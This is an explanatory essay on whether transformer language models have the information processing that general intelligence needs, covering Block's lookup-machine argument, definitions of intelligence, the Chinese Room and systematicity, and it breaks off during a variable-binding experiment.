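# Whether current AI architectures can do the information processing that general intelligence needs

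## Current AI systems and what is asked of them

General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about whether current AI systems have it or could acquire it. Part of the disagreement concerns information processing, the internal steps by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Behavioural tests assess only the outputs. In the Turing test, for instance, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think such tests are insufficient, because two systems could give the same answers while only one of them reached those answers intelligently. The philosopher Ned Block called this view psychologism.

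The debate is mostly about large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. Chatbots and coding agents run on these models. People in this debate have proposed several processes that a general intelligence would need: combining known parts into new thoughts, carrying out long chains of dependent steps, learning from few examples, keeping what it has learned, and representing how the world works.

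### One prompt through a language model

Given the prompt "Anna lent Ben a bike. The bike belongs to", the software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. This prompt would have about ten. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The two occurrences of "bike" start with the same vector, apart from information about position.

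These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, in a design called the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Each layer first moves information between positions in a step called attention. The model computes three shorter vectors at each position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The mixture goes back into the vector at the query's position. At the final word, "to", a well-trained model might put heavy weight on "Anna" and "lent", so that the vector there holds information about the owner. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

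In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) compare attention to memory lookup in a conventional computer program, because information at one position can direct attention to another. They add that transformers learn dependencies between distant words better than the recurrent networks that preceded them.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "to" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For example, "Anna" might get 0.9 and "Ben" 0.05. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. In a standard transformer, the number of layers stays the same however hard the question is.

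### How training sets the weights

The model learns during training that "lent" matters to ownership, without a programmer specifying it. Its weights, which can number in the billions or trillions, start out random. In pre-training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token in a piece of existing text, and the training software computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 3 if it was 0.05. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the loss, and the software shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. According to Griffiths and colleagues, this training also produces in-context learning, in which the model adapts to a few examples in its input without any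 change to its weights.

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, but not necessarily to answer well, so developers then use reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The clearest gains have come in mathematics and code, where programs can check answers automatically. The method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Developers normally freeze the weights after training, so conversations with users do not change them.

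Training of this kind has also made models better at using a chain of thought, intermediate text that a model writes and rereads while working on a problem. Suppose Ben sells Anna a helmet, Anna gives the bike to Carla, Carla swaps it for a guitar, and ten more transactions follow. A model can write down who owns the bike after each one. Every line it writes becomes input to later forward passes, so the work no longer has to fit into a single pass through the layers. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* describes these "reasoning models" as central to the last two years' improvements in capability. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes that users cannot turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2, the top model that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026.

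### Architecture, model and harness

The word "system" can refer to an architecture, a trained model or a harness, and arguments go wrong when they treat a claim about one as a claim about another. The architecture is the fixed plan of the computation, including the number and order of layers and the kind of attention. The trained model is the architecture together with the weights that training produced. The harness is the software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools and memory. For example, when the model outputs a request for a web search, the harness runs the search and feeds the result back as input.

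A harness can add a great deal to what a model can do. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration by Anthropic in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system with drivers, storage and a login screen. According to TecAdmin, a single call to Fable 5.2 returns at most 128,000 tokens, so work on that scale needs software that stores files, passes results between agents and calls the model repeatedly. It seems fairer to credit the prototype to the combined system than to the transformer alone.

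Comparisons between models are cleaner when the harness stays the same. Anthropic used the same harness to compare Fable 5.2 with rival models on a robot-control benchmark, according to a passage from its announcement quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* by the commentator thezvi. Product names can also mislead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. So if Fable refuses to answer a question about a virus, that is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

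Claims about the architecture itself concern either expressivity, which is what an architecture could compute with some setting of its weights, or learnability, which is whether training would in practice find such a setting. A proof that no weights let a transformer solve a certain problem in one forward pass is a result about expressivity. It covers every model with that architecture, though it may no longer apply once the model writes a chain of thought. A failed test shows only that one particular course of training did not produce the ability. Griffiths and colleagues report a case where the training was the problem. Networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically, and new architectures alone did not fix this. Meta-learning, in which a network trains on a long series of small learning problems, helped and required no change to the architecture.

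Among researchers who doubt that larger language models will be enough for general intelligence, some blame the structure of the models and others blame the way developers train them, according to the news outlet Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

### What the strongest systems can do

The record of current AI systems in late 2026 is very uneven. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the help of Claude. About a day later the communities around Lean, a programming language for machine-checkable proofs, and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported. Results on everyday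 research work are weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents in October completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), the November update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that this progress is also becoming more difficult to measure. METR had also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

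### Definitions of general intelligence

Whether a record like this amounts to general intelligence depends on the definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, and they chose the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argued that IQ was unsuitable because an IQ score only ranks a person within a human population, and that the memory and arithmetic items in some intelligence tests were unsuitable because they are trivial for a computer.

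Legg and Hutter's formula is a weighted sum of the total reward that an agent can expect to collect in each environment that a computer program could simulate. The weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count more, though every environment has some weight. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester cannot assume that a machine understands instructions, just as an experimenter cannot assume that a rat does. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell whether an agent failed to solve a task or failed to find out what the task was.

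The measure has practical and philosophical problems. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that it is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can approach the value but never deliver it exactly, which makes a real test awkward to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis, to justify the weights. This objection is serious because different weights could reverse the ranking of two agents. More important for the question of processing, the framework treats an agent as a rule that leads from past observations to actions, so any two agents with the same rule get the same score, whatever happens inside them.

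François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, a skill is little evidence of intelligence if it took enormous practice or if a designer built it in. The article in Transformer compares a learner driver in Florida, who had to log 50 supervised hours, with the AI model behind Waymo's self-driving cars, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. If the two drove equally well, the teenager would still be more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The gap would be smaller than the raw figures suggest, because the definition takes prior knowledge and experience into account, and teenagers bring years of seeing and moving to their first lesson. Judging a system's intelligence this way therefore requires knowing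 how it acquired its skill as well as how well it performs.

A third definition, common in informal discussion, is the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. It doesn't specify which human, or how many failures "almost" allows. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have tried to make the comparison with humans more exact by scoring several abilities separately.

The same machine can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a company trains a model on millions of worked examples from every existing desk job, until it does each job as well as a competent employee, and then freezes the weights. The next year somebody invents a board game. A person plays it decently after an afternoon, but the model needs a million practice games. The model can do almost all the cognitive tasks that people do, so it meets the third definition, but it learns new skills very inefficiently,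 so it fails Chollet's. Legg and Hutter's measure has no pass mark, and the model's score would depend on a vast range of environments unlike any desk job. A defender of Chollet might fairly add that picking up a new game is itself a cognitive task that humans can do, but the third definition counts it as one task among thousands, while Chollet's is about how efficiently a system learns such new tasks.

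### What to ask about each process

Whether a system already contains a process, whether someone could extend it to do so, and whether general intelligence needs the process are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. For example, a model might have no procedure for long multiplication inside a forward pass but still carry it out line by line in a chain of thought. The harness might instead pass the numbers to a calculator, so that the procedure runs in the combined system but not in the model, and one then has to decide whether that is good enough. Most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

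The evidence also differs by question. Experiments on a trained model and inspection of its internals can show whether it contains a process. Results about what an architecture can represent and learn help indicate whether an extension would work. Whether intelligence needs the process is partly a conceptual question, and humans are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts.

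### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. Griffiths and colleagues introduce them with Marr's example of bird flight, which one can explain in terms of aerodynamics and lift or in terms of feathers, muscles and bones. For a mind or a machine, the computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and representations the system uses, and the implementation level covers how neurons or chips physically realise both.

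The problem in the bike prompt is to name the owner. One procedure represents the loan and uses the fact that lending doesn't change ownership. Another, which takes less computation, outputs the first name in the text. Both give "Anna", and both could run on the same chips. They give different answers after "Ben borrowed a bike from Anna. The bike belongs to", where the second procedure outputs "Ben". Further prompts would rule out other shortcuts, but for any finite set of prompts, some different procedures would still give the same answers.

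Disputes about processing mostly concern this algorithmic level. A sceptic can accept that a model named the right owner, and that silicon is as good a material as any, but still object to how the model reached its answer. Psychologists also have difficulty inferring how people think from how they behave. Griffiths and colleagues argue that when people reason in accordance with logic, this does not show that they apply logical rules to symbols in their heads, because neural networks without such rules built in now produce much of the same behaviour.

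## Block's argument that intelligence depends on internal processing

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes the classic argument that behaviour cannot settle whether a system is intelligent. Block defends a strong form of psychologism, the view that intelligence depends on internal processing. He argues that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet differ in their processing so that one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being more intelligent than someone else.

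### From the Turing test to a capacity

Block repaired the Turing test in stages so that he could attack the best version of the idea that behaviour is enough for intelligence. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the test. This makes the test infallible, so it would make no sense to ask whether a machine that failed was intelligent but had a blown fuse. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass the test avoids that problem, but it still relies on human judges, who can be wrong. A good judge might recognise an intelligent machine by its odd style and fail it, and a gullible judge might pass a mindless program.

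Block's example of a mindless program was ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in about 200 lines of code to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for keywords. For example, "My father is afraid of everybody" triggered one of its stock questions about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In a later chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block reports that five of the ten judges at a 1991 contest in Boston mistook a version of ELIZA for a human.

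To remove the need for a judge, Block assumed for the sake of argument that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without presupposing intelligence, though he doubted that anybody could. Intelligence then becomes the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. But a paralysed person, or someone who has decided to play dumb, lacks this disposition and may still be intelligent. Because such people still have the capacity to reply sensibly, Block settled on what he called the neo-Turing Test conception, which equates intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, with the capacity to respond sensibly to any verbal input.

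This version survives the standard objections to behaviourism, the attempt to define mental states in terms of behaviour. One such objection is that a good actor can behave as if in pain without feeling any. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

### The lookup machine

Block then described a machine that does that. A judge can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagined a large team of clever programmers who list all of them and keep those in which one party's contributions make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one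 and prints its fourth. The programmers can model the replies on a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, to make them convincing. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead.

In a simpler version, the programmers write only one reply for each point a conversation can reach, and the conversations form a branching tree. Block gives sample remarks in the later chapter, where he renames the aunt Bubbles. The judge starts with "Explain general relativity", and the machine follows the branch for that sentence and prints "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." The judge then types "xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!" Judges are free to type nonsense, so the programmers have prepared a reply for this too, in which Bubbles says her nephew had warned her about weird messages. Suppose the judge now asks, "What was my first question?" For this sequence of remarks, the programmers would have stored something like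 "You wanted to know about relativity, dear." The machine seems to remember how the conversation began, but it has only followed a third branch. If the judge had opened with the weather, the same question would have led to a different stored reply.

The machine has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything the judge types, so it counts as intelligent on the neo-Turing Test conception. Block thought anyone who knew how it worked would see that it has the intelligence of a toaster. If he was right, that capacity is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

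Most of the dispute is about whether the machine lacks intelligence. To argue that it does, Block told a story about a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other, so the brilliance is theirs. Similarly, if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation. Block added in a footnote that the real defect is the machine's processing, which is of the most elementary sort, and not the borrowing. He thought a lookup machine that came into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent.

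Block's argument challenges some definitions of general intelligence more than others. Legg and Hutter's measure would give the lookup machine the same score as a person who behaved identically, so Block's example directly challenges it as an account of thought. Its defenders could reply that the measure is meant to capture the ability to achieve goals, whatever produces that ability. The machine does badly on Chollet's definition because its programmers put in all of its skills and it acquires none itself.

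### Martians and the missing account of richness

Block used a story about Martians who behave just like humans to answer the worry that psychologism is a prejudice in favour of creatures like us. The two species trade, read each other's journals and enjoy each other's films. Their psychologists then discover that the underlying mechanisms differ, as if two engineers had made different design choices. One design might draw inferences directly from English sentences. The other might first translate the sentences into an artificial language with a clearer logical structure, which takes extra work but makes the rules of inference simpler. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this difference that the Martians were not intelligent.

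Psychologism doesn't lead to that conclusion, because it rules out certain kinds of processing as sources of intelligent behaviour without requiring all intelligent behaviour to come from one kind. A person can deny that the lookup machine is intelligent and still accept that the Martians are. For the same reason, showing that an AI system works differently from a human brain doesn't by itself show that it lacks intelligence.

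Block said little about what kind of processing intelligence needs. He wrote that his machine lacks the necessary "richness" of processing, suggested that this might have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and admitted that he wished he could say more. He thought a counterexample could succeed without a full theory, just as one could refute a definition of life by pointing out that paper clips satisfied it. This is a fair reply to behaviourists, but it gives no way to judge a system less extreme than the lookup machine. Combining parts, long serial computation, learning from few examples, lasting memory and modelling the world are all candidates for this richness, and Block's argument provides no basis for choosing between them.

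### Whether the machine's size matters

The most common objection is that no such machine could exist. Block started from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them are meaningful and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version is smaller, because the machine has only one reply at each point. If the judge contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree has about 10^750 branches, still far too many to store.

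Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. The neo-Turing Test conception is a claim about what intelligence is, and one coherent counterexample refutes such a claim, even if it would need different laws of physics. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that the tapes could fit inside a human head. In the later chapter he said that the machine is not physically possible.

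In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is conceptually possible and calculates how long a test it could physically pass. The number of conversations its table must cover doubles with every extra bit of conversation, so the longest conversation it can cover, in bits, is roughly the base-2 logarithm of its storage. Shieber generously assumed that the universe could store at most 10^200 bits, which gives a conversation of about 670 bits. English carries about one bit per character, so this is around 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10^1200 bits, the limit would be only about 800 words.

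A refined version accounts for signal travel time, since a machine that has to answer promptly can't use memory a light-minute away. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated a limit of about 27 seconds for the densest storage he considered. For a machine a mile in radius that stores a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

But a machine might store only some conversations and be lucky in what the judge asks. In the 2007 paper, Shieber calculated how unlikely this is. If a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing well on more than 75 of 100 randomly chosen ones is below about 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations, the chance of reaching the same proportion falls to about 1 in 10^27. Real judges don't choose at random, so a machine that stored only likely openings would do better against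 an unimaginative judge than these figures suggest.

Shieber concluded that the memorising machine is no reason to reject the Turing test. He did not claim to have shown that passing the test suffices for intelligence, since some other argument against the test might still succeed. His calculation is compatible with Block's argument. Block was right that a machine could conceivably pass the test without being intelligent, but nobody who talks freely with a machine for an hour needs to worry that it is reading from a complete table. The more realistic worry is a machine that combines some memorised material with some processing, which Shieber's calculation doesn't rule out.

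Block himself suggested such a hybrid, with a small number of trees and tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that nobody has found tricks that would shrink the table enough and still leave the program trivial. He estimates that a judge limited to 500 characters of mostly common words has about 10^367 possible inputs at a single turn. He thinks anyone who could cut that number to a workable size would be doing serious AI research.

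### Whether the machine really lacks intelligence

McDermott also questions the intuition that the machine is stupid. Suppose cognitive science succeeds, and somebody writes a program that accurately models how Aunt Bertha thinks. The program can pass through only a finite number of states in an hour, so an automatic procedure could work out in advance what it would say after every possible series of inputs and record the results as a tree. This tree would be Block's machine, though nobody would have thought up the replies. McDermott regards it as an optimised version of the original program, and argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the tree with them too. He thinks people miss this because they look at the simple lookup step and ignore the whole tree.

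McDermott's argument shows that the table need not be a record of what programmers thought. But optimising a program into a table keeps its answers and discards the steps that led to them. A printed table of sines gives the same values as a calculation without doing any trigonometry. Block and the behaviourists disagree about whether intelligence survives the loss of these steps, so McDermott would need a further reason to think that it does.

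In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but blames its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. He argues that the example even supports some version of behaviourism. This requires the machine's behaviour to differ in some way from an intelligent person's. The difference cannot be a silly reply within the hour, because Block stipulated that all the stored replies are sensible. A behaviourist might say instead that the machine's words have no connection to its surroundings, because it would give the same weather report whether or not it was raining. Block would answer with a robot whose larger table covered sights and sounds as well as sentences. He argued that such a table was possible because an intelligent being's senses could deliver only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a finite time.

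The other obvious difference is that the machine cannot respond once the hour is up. Block replied that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. An objector could say that people would be able to go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, while the machine would still run out of tape. Block accepted that this difference is probably real. But describing it requires separating the mechanisms that handle language from memory and motivation, and a behaviourist is not entitled to appeal to inner mechanisms. He made the same point by distinguishing a system's competence, the ability it has, from its performance on a given occasion.

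### The definition that forbids exponential search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work, for example by ten. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed Block to consider amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts such an explosion. The lookup machine fails this condition, and people presumably meet it.

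Block replied that the amendment concedes his point, because a ban on exponential search is a condition on internal processing, even if a minimal one. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of the lookup machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not qualify, because our own methods may also become unworkable on long enough problems. Finally, he imagined a machine that calculates the movements of every particle in your body to predict what you would type. It could run for a year on the same equations without any explosion, but Block was inclined to say it would not be thinking either.

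Shieber pointed out that the lookup machine needs exponential storage, though it can find an entry in the table quickly. He therefore amended the definition to rule out exponential storage, and argued that this is a principled way to require that a system has not memorised its answers. In a blog post, Pruss (2024) similarly proposes limiting the machine's memory to within a factor of ten or so of human memory. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns the idea into a score. For a table, the score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, divided by the total number of bits in them. A table with a million entries of 1,000 bits each would score about 20 divided by a billion, and a larger table would score lower.

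All three proposals put a condition on what is inside the machine, so in Block's terms they are forms of psychologism. But Shieber's calculation implies that a long enough test could show from the outside that a machine meets the condition. Richness must also involve more than compactness, because a pocket calculator adds numbers without storing the answers, and few people would call it intelligent.

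### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room, a more famous thought experiment, leads to a much stronger conclusion, that running a program, however sophisticated, is not enough for understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers that a native speaker would find perfectly good. Searle still understands no Chinese, and he argued that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it would have nothing that he lacks.

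The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, his notes and the stored characters. The whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person understands English even though no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised program might amount to a second mind, with its own understanding, running on Searle's brain. The thought experiment doesn't settle whether this second mind exists, because Searle's reports about himself can't show whether it does.

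Block's argument allows that machines could think. He wrote that an intelligent machine would presumably have mechanisms for learning and problem solving, and that its intelligence would then be its own. He also held that some systems in which little people shuffle symbols are intelligent, provided that the causal relations among the system's states mirror those among our mental states. He once came close to Searle's position, suggesting that a robot controlled by a tiny Chinese speaker who looks up your psychology in a manual might simulate your thoughts without having any of its own. Shieber reports that Block later said this suggestion went too far.

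If Block is right, whether a language model understands anything depends on what its program does, so its architecture matters. On Searle's view, no model understands anything just by running its program, so a better architecture wouldn't help.

### How far a language model resembles the lookup machine

Language models resemble Block's machine in some ways. Humans wrote most of the text they learn from, so some of their output may reflect those people's intelligence rather than the models' own. Their weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, as the machine's tape does. A model can also recite the opening of a famous speech word for word, which would be hard to do without having stored it in some form. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites research showing that large models can encode individual input-output pairs in superposition, meaning that many items overlap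 in the same parts of the network.

A language model is far too small to be a table of conversations. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes. Block guessed that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences. If so, a table with just one bit for each sentence would need about 60 times as much storage as the model, even without any replies or any conversations longer than one sentence. The model must therefore use the same weights for a vast number of different inputs, and much of what it has learned must be regularities that apply to many of them.

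These regularities allow a model to handle inputs it has never seen. *Representation in large language models* contrasts this with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot give the answer to 13 × 12. The paper concludes that the lookup view is highly implausible in the cases it discusses. It also warns that success on new inputs doesn't prove that a model is using internal representations of what the inputs are about. A system could, for instance, find the most similar text in its training data and adjust a few words. This would go beyond a lookup table but still be much less than most people mean by reasoning.

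If a model correctly proved a theorem that nobody had proved before, it could not have memorised the proof. This would be strong evidence that such systems can do more than repeat what people have already written. It would be weaker evidence about how the model reached the proof, because a new proof can combine familiar techniques with new ideas in any proportion.

Memorisation and more general processing can also occur in the same model. If someone changes one detail of a famous riddle and a model still gives the original answer, it seems to be retrieving that answer, but the same model could still solve a new riddle correctly. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe Blockhead as retrieving answers instead of processing its inputs flexibly and efficiently. For a language model, this contrast is a matter of degree and can vary by task.

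*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) similarly argues that Block's objection is much less plausible for a system that learns, such as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It says the harder problem is that people know the internal structure of such systems only in outline. For example, knowing that a model isn't a lookup table doesn't show whether it named the owner of Anna's bike by representing the loan or by relying on a pattern in how sentences about lending usually continue.

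## Combining known parts into new thoughts

If a model works out who owns the bike in "Anna lent Ben a bike" by representing the loan, it has to keep track of who lent and who borrowed. It should then also cope with "Ben lent Anna a bike", which has the same parts in different roles. Systematicity means that a mind able to think one thought can also think its structural variants. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that human thought is systematic and that neural networks do not explain why.

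Systematicity should also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, there are 100 million sentences of the form "John saw Mary", and no learner could meet them all. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) suggest that the number of examples needed should grow roughly in proportion to the number of concepts for a systematic learner, but exponentially for an unsystematic one.

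### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) explains the argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". A symbolic system stores this as I(a,b,c), where I is the relation of introducing and a, b and c stand for Ann, Bill and Claire. These symbols are parts of the stored formula, and a general rule allows any of a, b and c in any of the three places. A system that can build I(a,b,c) can therefore by default build I(b,a,c), "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". Inference works the same way. Replacing a with a variable gives "Someone introduced Bill to Claire", and replacing b gives "Ann introduced someone to Claire".

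A neural network might represent "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as a pattern of activity across thousands of units, with no part of the pattern standing for Ann alone. A network can have that pattern without having one for "Bill introduced Ann to Claire", so somebody could build a network that understood the first sentence but not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn called a mind like that "punctate" and held that no human has one.

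Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint was that networks don't explain systematic behavior, not that they can never produce it. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) note in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that the two had no objection in principle to treating a network as the hardware on which a symbolic system runs. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the complaint with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list with four entries would handle this language perfectly and might even be the most efficient way to do so. But if every mind that speaks the language has exactly these four sentences, the list doesn't explain why, because a list of three would have been just as possible. An analysis into two terms and a relation does explain it.

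This is close to Block's distinction between a machine that looks up sensible replies and one that works them out. For AI, the difference matters in practice for untested sentences. If nobody knows what causes a network's systematic behaviour, its success on a thousand sentences gives limited assurance about the next one.

### Aizawa's objection to the symbolic side

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that symbolic systems don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) recounts his example of a machine that has symbols for John, Mary, Jane and some verbs. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reversed sentences. Although the machine builds every sentence from meaningful parts, it can represent John loving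 Mary but not Mary loving John.

Someone who argues that intelligence needs symbols might require a recursive grammar, whose rules can apply to their own output. This would guarantee that a machine able to represent a sentence could also represent its negation, and the negation of that. It wouldn't guarantee that a machine able to represent "John loves Mary" could also represent "Mary loves John".

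Aizawa also thought that connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, could not solve the problem just by adding an assumption that makes their networks systematic. He compared this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky, and Ptolemy needed a separate assumption to tie their motion to the Sun's. In Copernicus's system, the same fact follows from the basic layout. Eponon and colleagues regard chain of thought and training on human feedback as additions like Ptolemy's, which correct particular failures in an architecture that neither requires nor rules out systematicity.

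Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that someone could design a symbolic system with gaps, for instance by adding a rule that only Ann may introduce people. They reply that the gap takes extra work, because the restriction makes the system more complex. This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the original claim, because it means that symbolic systems make systematicity the simplest option without making it necessary. It also leaves open whether some kinds of training make systematicity the simplest option for a network.

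### How a network can bind roles to fillers

Any system that distinguishes "John saw Mary" from "Mary saw John" needs variable binding, which temporarily assigns an item to a role. Suppose a network represents John as the vector (1, 2) and Mary as (3, 1). If it only adds the vectors of the people in a sentence, it gets (4, 3) for both sentences, so the result doesn't record who saw whom.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed binding each filler to its role with a tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Let John be (1, 2), Mary be (3, 1), the role of seer be (1, 0) and the role of seen be (0, 1). Binding John to the seer role gives a two-by-two grid with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). Binding Mary to the seen role gives rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). The sum, with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), represents "John saw Mary". "Mary saw John" gets a different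 grid, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). To recover the seer from the first grid, the network multiplies each row by the seer vector, number by number, and adds up the results. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. Together these form (1, 2), the vector for John.

With these roles, each person gets a column. But the method also works if the roles are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The grid for "John saw Mary" then has rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), and every number in it depends on both people. Multiplying the grid by (1, 1) gives (2, 4), which is twice the vector for John. A network can therefore recover the parts of a thought even when no single unit stands for any of them. The disadvantage is that the grids can get large. Binding a filler of 1,000 numbers to a role of 50 takes a grid of 50,000. Smolensky also had to design this structure into the network. According to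 Goodale and Mascarenhas, he agreed that systematicity follows almost automatically in a symbolic system but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a connectionist one.

Attention gives transformers another way to fetch the item that fills a role. Suppose the key at John's position encodes "seer", the key at Mary's position encodes "seen", and the values encode the people. A query for the seer then matches John's key and brings back John's value. This is closely related to Smolensky's grid, and would give exactly the same result if the model multiplied each value by its raw match score without first turning the scores into weights that add up to one. So the architecture can express binding, but this doesn't show that trained models use it.

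### Experiments on binding inside transformers

Researchers study how a model works by changing something inside it and observing the effect on its answer. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on 450,000 short programs. Each program had sixteen lines that assigned values to variables and a last line that named the variable whose value the model had to give. For example, a program might contain b = 8, q = b and z = q among other lines and end by naming z. The model had to follow chains of up to four assignments and ignore the irrelevant lines. It answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

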